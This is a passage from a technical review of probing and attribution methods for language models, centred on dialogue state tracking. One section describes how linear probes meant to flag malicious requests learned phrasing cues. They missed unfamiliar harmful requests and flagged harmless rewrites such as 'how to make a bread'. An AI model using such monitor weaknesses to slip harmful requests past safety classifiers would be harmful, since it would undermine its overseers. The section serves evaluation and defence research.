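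The check is weaker than it looks, because a single layer of attention can already bring words from the conversation to the last token. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed the last token of users' requests for three properties, such as whether a request needs outside information. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the first layer's output were 87% to 93% accurate on validation data, and probes on the best later layers reached 99%. Much of the task apparently requires little more than a mixture of the request's words.

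### Classifiers that see only the text

To measure how well the words alone predict the label, researchers train a classifier without the language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a careful version for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with less weight for words that occur in most prompts (a scheme called TF-IDF). Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, using the same data split as the probe. The researchers also tried adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters and the length of the prompt, and used the best of these as the baseline. Because the probe is the same kind of classifier, any difference in score comes from the input.

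Comparing a probe with a text classifier only on overall accuracy can hide labels that are predictable from the words alone. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports probes that identify what a model is doing at each step of its written reasoning. The probes beat the best text classifier overall in all three models, but not on the step of breaking a problem into parts, which the models express in stock phrases. The same may be true of dialogue acts such as thanking or saying goodbye, which have few wordings. This would fit the experiments of Saleh and colleagues, in which plain word vectors did well.

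For dialogue state, the baseline should be able to use word order. In the restaurant dialogue, "north" and "centre" each appear once, so a word count cannot show which came second, and even a crude probe might beat it. The rule "take the area mentioned last" is much harder to beat. Another option is a sentence embedding, a vector from a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It can reflect some word order and context but may blur exact values.

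If the probe beats all of these, it has access to information they don't capture. If it only matches the best of them, it may still have reached its score in a different way. Checking this requires test items whose wording suggests a different answer from the correct one.

### Changing the wording or the meaning

Dokme and Heck tested whether a probe can tell which of two values is current, using both new wordings and misleading cues. They left one way of changing a value, the explicit correction, out of the training data. In half of the 960 test items the value mentioned last was current, and in the other half the user had gone back to the earlier one. A probe that had learned only the last-mention rule would therefore score 50%, but it would have scored 100% if users had always stuck to their latest choice. The probes scored 51% to 59% overall and 47% to 54% on the corrections, depending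 on the model.

Probes meant to detect malicious requests have failed more severely. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden state of the last token, using one set of malicious requests and one set of ordinary ones. On held-out requests from the same sets, accuracy exceeded 98% for models from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped on malicious requests from sets the probes had not seen. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and with a different training set it fell to 15.2%. Accuracy on new ordinary requests stayed much higher, at 86% and 94%, so the probes tended to classify unfamiliar requests as harmless.

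Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how the requests in each set were phrased. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words or short word sequences, did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets, with most scores above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These rewrites are harmless, but the Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench labeled only 20.6% of them benign. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probe labeled 96.0% of them benign.

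The rewrites are strong evidence that the probe relied on phrasing. The recovery on the paraphrases is weaker evidence, because "benign" is again the right answer and these probes tend to give it for anything unfamiliar. Single words also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Choo and colleagues' probes held up better. They labelled each request on three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained a linear probe for each property on 1,600 requests. Half of the requests came in groups of eight that shared a scenario, with one request for each combination of labels, so that words about hotels, for example, would not predict any one label.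 The other half came largely from existing benchmarks and were not balanced in this way.

They also built 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers, to filter out ambiguous ones. The table gives the share of requests for which all three labels were right, with the probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

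| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's lead over word counts doubled, from 11 points to 22, which is hard to explain if it used the same cues. Probes on three other models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did about as well. But the probe also lost 34 points, so it must have relied partly on wording, unless the misleading requests are harder. On requests designed to mislead about changes to the world, the Llama probe still got that property right 97% of the time, but on those designed to mislead about processing, it was right only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

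These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. In the earlier experiments, malicious and ordinary requests came from different collections, each with its own style. Choo and colleagues removed at least some of the links between topic and label before training. The tasks also differ, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the training data.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

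Some researchers make the stronger claim that hidden states contain more information than the model expresses. If this held for dialogue state, a probe might find the area the user wanted even when the model searched the wrong one, and an engineer could use the probe's output to correct the search. Most of the evidence so far concerns factual questions.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took fifty questions and recorded the hidden state after the correct answer and after several wrong ones. They averaged the differences to get a direction from wrong to right. For a new question, they chose the candidate answer whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, by up to 32 points on two sets of factual questions and by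 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They infer that the models contain information about correctness that their output does not use.

But the candidates' wording could also explain the gain. If the correct answers in a benchmark tend to be longer or more cautious, fifty labelled examples may be enough to learn that pattern. A direction learned from ordinary factual questions did not work on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to separate directions for different kinds of correctness, but we would expect the same failure if each direction had picked up the wording typical of correct answers in one benchmark.

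*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier that sees the candidate answer but not the question. In the researchers' task, an ant moves around a grid and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Wrong candidates were the true endpoints of other items, so the answer alone didn't show whether it was correct, and the classifier scored exactly 0.5, or chance. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own preference between answers scored 0.59, so the hidden states did contain additional information. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. When models wrote out their answers normally, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes.

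Other recent comparisons also find modest gains:

- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best classifier based on features of the prompt by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds.
- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060 over signals from the output. On one task, the identity of the item in question was enough for an AUROC of 0.98 with Qwen.
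- In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions beat word counts by 0.11. Adding hidden states to all the other predictors combined raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

Choo and colleagues report a much larger gap. When they described the three properties to Llama 3.1 8B, showed it four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests, it got all three labels right 68% of the time, against 94% for the probe. However, the probe was trained on 1,600 labelled requests, so some of the gap must come from learning the labelling rules, such as the rule that "find a hotel" does not count as a change to the world even if the user means to book one.

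Hidden states thus sometimes contain information beyond what the model expresses, but usually not much when the comparison is fair. A dialogue probe should therefore outperform both a text classifier and the probabilities that the model assigns to "north" and "centre".

### What the probe learned and what the model lacks

The malicious-request experiments leave open whether the models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Training a probe selects whatever separates the labels in the training data, and the model may also contain a better signal that was not needed to separate those labels.

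Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, one for phrasing and one for harm. Malicious requests in the training data have the values (3, 1) and ordinary ones have (−3, −1), so either number alone would separate the two groups perfectly. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights gives phrasing three times the weight of harm, because the phrasing number is larger and provides more separation for the same weight. The probe then gives a malicious request a score of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A harmless rewrite with the same phrasing has the values (3, −1) and scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so the probe flags it with almost the same confidence. The harm number is correct in every case, so a new probe trained on requests in which phrasing and harm vary independently would give phrasing no weight and classify the rewrite correctly.

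Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the models have such a signal. They asked three of the models directly whether requests were malicious, and the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on two malicious and two ordinary sets. The models had not been trained on those labels, so they could not have learned the style of each set from them, as the probes had. But the researchers asked only about the original requests, in which alarming words and actual harm still occur together. Asking about the harmless rewrites would be a better test.

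In Dokme and Heck's dialogue experiments, a linear probe at the decision site in Llama 3.1 70B identified the current value in 54% of test items, barely better than guessing. The model itself chose the right value in both dialogues of a pair 72% of the time, so it must have had the information somewhere, even though the probe did not detect it.

Nor does a probe that passes every check show that the model itself doesn't rely on cues, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Choo and colleagues did not ask the models to classify the misleading requests, so their results don't show whether the models would have been misled. Only tests of the model's own behaviour, such as counterfactual pairs, can show whether it relies on cues.

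The best remedy for the probe is training data in which the cue does not predict the label. A probe for the current area needs equal numbers of dialogues in which users switch to the centre and dialogues in which they consider the centre but return to the north, with varied wording in both. The same applies to probes for the user's characteristics, which researchers often train on statements that contain the answer.

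## Where instruction-tuned models hold slots and values

A probe placed on the word "centre" will usually find the value "centre", because that word is the input at that position. It is less obvious whether the model carries the value forward to the point where it acts. Dokme and Heck measured this in eight instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as well as to predict text. The models come from four families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Mistral (7 and 24 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 and 32 billion).

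The restaurant dialogue has an example of each position they compared. Suppose the model has to write a search after the third turn, in which the user asks for the phone number. The prompt contains the dialogue, followed by an instruction to write the search constraints on one line, starting with the domain. The mention sites are "north" in the first turn and "centre" in the second. The decision site is the last token of the prompt. A correct search includes "area: centre". A third position is inside the search, right after "area:", where the model is about to write the value.

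### Domains, slots and requests at the decision site

At the decision site, linear probes recovered the active domain with an F1 of 0.926 to 0.976, the constrained slots with 0.752 to 0.808, and the requested information with 0.662 to 0.802. The labels came from MultiWOZ and covered seven domains, 35 slots and 46 kinds of request. In the restaurant dialogue, a slot probe would most likely detect price range, food and area, but occasionally miss one or add another, such as the booking day.

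Only the request score rose with model size in every family. The larger model had a lower slot score in three of the four families, and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest domain score. The lower slot scores don't mean that larger models represent slots less well, because the fixed layer may suit them less.

They also tested whether the information is compact by restricting the probe to 32 of several thousand directions. They compared this probe with the random directions and shuffled labels already described for Qwen2.5-7B, and with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels and picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The table gives F1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

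| What the probe predicts | Full hidden state | 32 directions learned from the labels | 32 directions of greatest variation | 32 directions learned from shuffled labels | 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.970 | 0.828 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Constrained slots | 0.757 | 0.430 | 0.324 | 0.301 | 0.153 |
| Requested information | 0.768 | 0.366 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.049 |

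The pattern seen in Qwen2.5-7B holds for all eight models. Random directions gave a domain score of 0.52 to 0.61, and directions learned from shuffled labels gave 0.67 to 0.76, apparently because the topic of a conversation affects so much of the hidden state that almost any probe picks it up.

The learned directions kept 51% to 58% of the full score for slots and 33% to 59% for requests. Part of the information therefore fits in 32 directions, but a lot of it lies outside any set of 32 that training found. All these controls use the same hidden states, so they can't show how well a classifier would do with only the text of the conversation.

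### Values at the mention and three turns later

For exact values, Dokme and Heck selected cases in which the user had stated the value exactly three turns before the decision site. They excluded default values, which left 3,255 cases from 922 dialogues. They scored the probes at both positions on the same cases, so neither position had easier examples. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on these cases once the slot name is in place.

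| Model | At the mention | At the decision site | After the slot name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0% | 18.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 24.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 18.4% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.7% | 21.5% | 87.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99.3% | 18.6% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.5% | 20.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 20.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 31.3% | 94.2% |

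Accuracy was 67 to 81 percentage points lower at the decision site than at the mention. Including the default values raises decision-site accuracy to between 30% and 43%, but the gap remains large.

The decision site is also an early place to look for a value. The instruction requires the model to begin with the domain, so the next word it writes there is "domain", and "centre" comes several tokens later. A model that prepares only what it is about to write does not need the value yet. It does need some information about which constraints the search will contain, either now or soon after, and the probes could read that information.

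### After the slot name

To test this, Dokme and Heck added the start of a search to the prompt, such as "domain: restaurant; area:", as if the model had already written it. They then trained the same kind of probe on the last token. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%, which was 44 to 69 points higher than at the decision site.

The improvement must come from the model, which brings the value to the current position once the text calls for an area. The added words gave the probe no new information, because it was already specific to the area slot and could predict only areas. The improvement also shows that the labels did not cause the poor readings at the decision site, since the cases and their labels were the same.

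Some values remained hard to read even there. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 82% to 98% for slots with a small set of categories, such as area, but only 3% to 36% for names, times and booking counts. For names, one plausible reason is that the model needs only the first token to start writing one and can then copy the rest from the conversation. This wouldn't explain booking counts, which are usually a single digit. But the search instruction leaves times and booking counts out of its list of permitted slots, so asking for them at this point may be unnatural for the model.

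An experiment with a different task found much the same pattern. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B a description of the contents of seven boxes, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and the researchers probed the final word. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box just named were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the probes covering all the boxes fell far short of the score they could have reached.

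Tang and colleagues also probed the words that describe each operation, in case the model updates a box's contents there and looks them up later. They could not read the updated contents at those words either. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant mentions when the question arrives. The dialogue results fit this conclusion well.

In the restaurant dialogue, a probe would probably be able to read "north" and "centre" at the words themselves. At the decision site, it would detect that the user is looking for a restaurant, has constrained the area and wants a phone number, but it would usually fail to name the area. After "area:", it would name an area with good accuracy. But Dokme and Heck counted a reading as correct if it matched the value the user had stated three turns earlier, whether or not the user had since replaced it. Their scores therefore don't show whether the area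 read after "area:" is the current one.

### What the architecture settles in advance

Dokme and Heck tested 304 cases where a user changes a value, drawn from 258 dialogues in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The probe had to choose between the old and new values, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the words where the user had stated the old value, the probe chose that value 87% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. At the words for the new value, it chose the new one 89% to 94% of the time.

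These scores are lower than those on MultiWOZ, even though the probe had only two options. That is probably because there were only 458 changes to train on and the probe used only the last token of each value. A probe trained at one of the two mentions was also 79% to 88% accurate at the other, so it must have used something about the value besides its position in the dialogue.

The causal mask guarantees that the vector at "north" stays the same after the change, so the survival of the old value is not a discovery about how models remember. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a form of attention in which later text can alter part of what an earlier token passes on. The guarantee holds for the eight models, which use standard causal attention, but it might not hold for a future design.

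The architecture doesn't determine what happens at later positions, so the poor readings at the decision site are a genuine finding. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) show that models sometimes carry details forward. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight fictional characters, each with a trait such as patience or ambition, and probed its activations at the full stops. A character's trait was almost perfectly readable within that character's own description. It was also readable in the next character's description, where the model encoded it along largely separate directions. The traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except the first character's.

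The model made only limited use of these carried-over traits. It used them to determine which character came after another and whether neighbours had conflicting traits. But when asked for the name of the tall character, it used the original description, although the same information could also be read at later positions. So even if a probe had found every slot value at the decision site, the model might still have retrieved those values from earlier in the conversation.

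### Testing for the current value

After the switch from the north to the centre, a model needs to establish the current binding, that is, which of the two values for the area now applies. Dokme and Heck looked for this at the decision site with a probe that scores each candidate value:

s(h, v) = (W h) · e(v).

Here h is the hidden state, e(v) is a vector representing the value v, and W is a learned matrix. The probe selects the higher-scoring candidate. Because it compares the hidden state with a description of each value, it can also handle values that have no trained weights of their own.

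The test consisted of 480 counterfactual pairs of dialogues that differed only in the user's final cue. Half of the 960 dialogues were recency-incongruent, meaning that the user went back to the earlier value.

The probes chose the current value in 51% to 59% of the dialogues, and in 49% to 64% of the recency-incongruent ones. The 64% came from Mistral 7B, but the same probe scored 43% when the last value was current, because it chose the earlier value more often in both cases. On the Schema-Guided Dialogue changes, the probes scored 48% to 58%. OLMo 2 32B had the best result on the pairs, with 59%, but scored 48% on these changes, so any small signal its probe found did not transfer.

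A linear probe might fail because the model stores the answer in a more complicated form. To test this, Dokme and Heck trained two kinds of small neural network on the hidden states of the four smallest models. One transformed the hidden state before comparing it with the candidates, and the other processed the hidden state and a candidate together. They scored 49% to 56%, compared with 51% to 56% for the linear probes on the same models.

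### How the models themselves chose

The researchers also recorded which value each unmodified model favoured in the same dialogues. A pair of dialogues counts as correct only if the model gets both right.

| Model | Probe, single dialogues | Model, single dialogues | Model, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 2.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 46.3% | 21.0% |
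| Mistral 7B | 53.4% | 58.0% | 25.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 59.1% | 68.9% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 51.7% | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0% | 75.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 84.2% | 72.1% |

Tossing a coin for each dialogue would get 25% of the pairs right, so none of the four smallest models did clearly better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B did far worse. Its two scores imply that it got exactly one dialogue right in about 81% of the pairs, as happens when a model favours the same value regardless of the final cue.

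The larger model in each family did much better. Llama 3.1 70B got 72% of all pairs right, and 83% of those with an explicit user correction. It still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, although each dialogue was short and contained only two candidate values for the slot.

### Why a weak probe does not show missing knowledge

For the largest models, whether the probe is right is almost unrelated to whether the model is right. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 82% of the time when the probe was wrong and 86% of the time when it was right. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figure was about 76% in both cases. The probe can hardly be reading whatever the model relies on, so its low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

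The information might be spread over other tokens, such as those of the user's final cue. It might be at the decision site in a form that none of the probes could extract, although this is less likely for the four models on which the researchers tried neural networks. Or the model might work out which value applies only when it is about to write it. The jump in value accuracy after the slot name makes this last explanation attractive, but Dokme and Heck did not repeat the current-binding test at that position, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

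Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences for meals, music or ways of learning, and ended each with a question about one of those preferences. After the question, at the point where the answer begins, a linear probe on the final layer chose the current value from 21 options with 91.2% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 89.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In half of the dialogues, the user mentions an old value again after the last change, so a probe that always chose the last value mentioned could not have scored this high.

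The models' own answers were much worse, even though the information was available when they answered. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 589 of the 1,200 dialogues. In those dialogues, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. The corresponding figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 82%. With shuffled labels, the average probability was between 3% and 6%.

These are two of the models that did badly on the counterfactual pairs, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that the current value is missing from the hidden states either. The experiments differ in more than probe position, though. Guo and colleagues read the last layer, while Dokme and Heck read one about 70% of the way up. Guo and colleagues' 21 values also recurred throughout the training and test dialogues, whereas the counterfactual pairs tested the probe on value pairs and wordings that weren't used to choose its settings.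 A direct comparison would require training both kinds of probe on the same dialogues, at positions before and after the slot name.

All these models acted or answered without first reasoning in writing, which may matter a great deal. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two models manage files that a background program kept locking and unlocking. The program announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the models had to infer its state from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted locked files, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, again without reasoning, its answers favoured the outdated state.

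An assistant that reasons before it searches could write "the user switched from the north to the centre" and then draw on that sentence, which would repeat the current value close to the decision. Newer models may also have other ways of linking details to the entities they belong to. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which require a model to attach two facts to the same word. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B struggled with these sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them correctly.

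## Tracing a prediction to words and testing for surface cues

Unlike probes, which start from a model's hidden states, attribution methods start from its output and estimate how much each word of the conversation contributed to it. Suppose that after the third turn of the restaurant dialogue, a model writes "area:" followed by "centre". It may have registered that the user replaced the north with the centre. Or it may have picked the last area in the text, or favoured the centre because most restaurants in its training data are there. Attribution scores can suggest which words mattered, but researchers have to change a surface cue and run the model again to establish that the model relies on it.

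Most methods explain a single number, F. To explain why the model wrote "centre" rather than "north", a sensible choice is

F = log( p(centre) / p(north) ),

which is positive if the model favours the centre. The probability of "centre" alone would be a worse choice, because it would also give credit to words that make every area more likely.

### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out occlusion removes a word, runs the model again and records how far F falls:

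occlusion(i) = F(all words) − F(all words except i).

The table applies this to the second turn, "Actually, make it the centre instead." The numbers are invented.

| Words removed | F |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| "Actually" | 3 |
| "instead" | 3 |
| "Actually" and "instead" | 0 |
| "centre" | −4 |

With all the words present, "centre" is about 20 times as likely as "north". Removing "centre" lowers F by 7, so its occlusion score is 7. "Actually" and "instead" each score 0, because either word alone is enough to signal a change. The two areas become equally likely only when both words are removed. Occlusion therefore misses words that can substitute for each other. This is a serious weakness in dialogue, because people often signal a change twice.

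Deleting a word also leaves odd text such as "make it the instead", and F may fall partly because the model has rarely seen such text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping the word's position but leaving the word unspecified. The score then compares the response's probability given the actual word with its probability when any word in the vocabulary could fill that position.

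### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal better with interchangeable words. Imagine adding the words to the dialogue one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in F at the moment it joins. For n words,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and i) − F(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in S.

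In this example, again with invented numbers, the rest of the dialogue stays fixed and only "Actually", "centre" and "instead" are added, in each of the six possible orders. F is −4 without "centre", 0 with "centre" alone, and 3 with "centre" and at least one of the other two words. "Centre" raises F by 7 in the four orders where another word comes before it, and by 4 in the two orders where it comes first. Its value is the average, (4 × 7 + 2 × 4) / 6 = 6. "Actually" and "instead" each add 3 in the one order where they come second, right after "centre", so each gets 3 / 6 = 0.5.

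The three Shapley values add up to 7, the difference between having all three words and having none. Occlusion gives a different result here because it measures only the effect of deleting one word while keeping the others. It correctly shows that deleting "instead" alone would change nothing, while the Shapley value also reflects what "instead" could contribute when other words are missing.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real dialogues, since sixty tokens have more than 10^18 subsets, so researchers approximate them. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine Shapley values with a search for similar cases in a precomputed store and report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on four benchmarks. They targeted numbers, years and names in a response, which are similar to slot values.

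### Following the gradient

Gradient methods avoid rerunning the model for every word. A gradient shows how fast F would change if one changed a token's input vector very slightly. Write x(i) for that vector. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

score(i) = x(i) · ∂F/∂x(i).

Gradient times input scores every token with one forward and one backward pass through the network, but a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose we fade in the word "centre" from nothing (α = 0) to full strength (α = 1), and F rises steadily from −4 to 3 by α = 0.5 and then stays at 3. The slope at full strength is zero, so gradient times input gives "centre" a score of 0, although removing the word would lower F by 7.

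Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, average the gradient along the whole path. The path starts from a baseline input b, such as vectors of zeros, and ends at the real input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) dα, where the gradient is taken at b + α(x − b) and α runs from 0 to 1.

In the invented example, the slope is 14 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 7 and "centre" gets its full score back. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all tokens add up to the total change in F:

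Σ IG(i) = F(x) − F(b).

Completeness helps check the calculation, because a sum that is far off means the path needs more steps. It doesn't guarantee that each token gets the right share, and a different baseline can change the shares. A vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so the points along the path are inputs the model never receives in normal use.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

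The model already computes attention weights, but they don't directly measure how much each word contributes to a prediction. A weight specifies only how much of a vector the layer mixes in. If the position where the model writes the area gives "centre" a weight of 40%, the word's contribution need not be 40%. In the later layers, the vector at "instead" may carry information from "centre", and attention to "instead" would then pass on the area without showing where it came from. A large weight also matters little if later layers don't use the information it brings in. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, so a large model has hundreds of sets that need not agree.

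*Learn to Focus* (2021) gives an example from an older dialogue state tracker. The slots for the number of nights and the number of guests both attended most to the word "3", which was the number of guests, so the word weights did not distinguish the two slots. The tracker got the nights right because it also weighted whole turns, and the slot for nights gave almost no weight to the turn containing the "3". TRADE, a well-known tracker that does not weight turns, wrongly entered three nights.

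Attention can still be useful if researchers calibrate it against the effects of removing words. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) treated the weights of each head as a separate feature and used removal experiments to learn how much each head should count. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from methods that remove words many times, and required much less computation. They note that averaging over heads had already proved unreliable.

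### Checking an attribution by deleting words

When methods disagree, a deletion test can help researchers choose between them. They rank the words by score, delete the highest-ranked ones and measure how far F falls. If the ranking is good, F should fall faster than when they delete words at random. They can also delete the lowest-ranked words first, which should change F little. In the invented example, occlusion puts "Actually" and "instead" at the bottom, but deleting both lowers F from 3 to 0, which shows that the ranking is wrong.

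*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to compare gradient methods on six language models and two text collections. Methods that measured a token's effect on the model's whole distribution over next words beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. The texts were passages and translations, not task-oriented dialogues, so the methods might rank differently for a choice between two areas.

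Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion because both create unnatural text. They also favour methods that learned from deletions. Passing the test shows that the model is sensitive to the deleted words, but those words may be surface cues.

### Attribution across several turns

Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to apply these methods to intent classification or state tracking in large language models. This is surprising, because both tasks suit the methods. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated feature attribution on closed-ended tasks such as classification, and it is harder to apply to open-ended text. State tracking can also be closed-ended, as when a model chooses an area from a short list.

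The closest recent work traces information through conversations with assistants that use tools. If the assistant in the restaurant dialogue had confirmed the change with "I'll look in the centre", a later search could draw on that sentence, and ordinary attribution might not trace the search back to the user. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) therefore apply attribution repeatedly in *Tokengeist*. Their method scores all earlier turns, selects up to three, and traces each assistant turn among them in the same way until it reaches text from the user or the system prompt. It traces a tool's result back to the assistant's request to that tool.

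In one example, an airline assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass points to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Applying the method repeatedly leads back to the customer's statement about a health problem and to the user ID the assistant had used to look up the booking.

The tests used 3,970 passages from 685 conversations and four open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. A single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated method found 82% to 94%. A method can find more sources just by returning more turns, but F1 for the links between turns, which penalizes wrong links, also rose by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based scores. The reference answers came from language models, and people checked only a small share. Many of the conversations also came from GPT-4.1,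 while the attention weights came from smaller models that read the transcript afterwards. For those conversations, the traces show where the information could have come from but not what GPT-4.1 used.

*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) scores the tokens of a dialogue's history by combining attention weights with gradients, using the likelihood of the final answer as F. It tests factual question answering, where users don't revise constraints.

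*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses a simpler method, counting which documents models cite when they summarize material that arrives over several turns. In summaries at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 8% to documents from turn two or three. Models generally cited documents from the first and last turns more than those from the middle, though this effect was usually weaker in better models. Because citations are part of the model's answer, they may not show which documents influenced what it wrote.

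In *Less is More*, Feng, Qu and Haffari (2023) removed whole utterances from 160 everyday and emotional-support conversations in which annotators had marked the utterances that directly caused each human reply. On the support conversations, removing the marked utterances changed the chatbot BlenderBot's replies only a little, and their word overlap (BLEU) with the original replies was 0.86. Removing the same number of unmarked utterances reduced the overlap to 0.48. Feng, Qu and Haffari conclude that the model relies heavily on utterances that people would consider irrelevant.

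However, the annotators had marked the utterances that led to the human's reply, and BlenderBot often wrote a different reply. In one example, the human asks how long the other person has been studying online, while BlenderBot says goodbye. An utterance that didn't cause the question may well have caused the goodbye. Measuring the likelihood BlenderBot assigns to the human replies avoids this problem, and the difference nearly disappears on this measure. BlenderBot's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, rose from 12.2 to 12.4 without the marked utterances and to 13.1 without the same number of other utterances.

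### From influential words to suspected cues

Attribution can help researchers choose which surface cues to test. They collect the words that influence a model most across many examples, decide which of them shouldn't matter, and change those words while keeping the right answer the same.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) automated much of this for classifiers of movie, restaurant and product reviews. They multiplied each word's attention weight by the probability of the predicted label and averaged the result over all reviews, with a penalty for rare words. They then compared the scores on two datasets. A word such as "Spielberg" is suspect because it may matter only for movies, whereas "good" should matter in any kind of review.

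A word like "delicious" looks equally suspect by this criterion, although it is a good reason to classify a restaurant review as positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each suspicious word with synonyms and measured the loss of accuracy. In one negative product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the classifier's prediction to positive.

Comparing datasets can reveal a cue only if the cue works in one dataset and not in the other. In dialogue, the comparison would probably miss the rule "take the area mentioned last", because the rule gives the right answer in almost every dataset. A list of influential words can't contain the rule either, because it isn't a word.

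### Testing whether a model uses a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces the list of words with small programs that return true or false for any text. These programs can test for patterns such as "the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first". The paper studies BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

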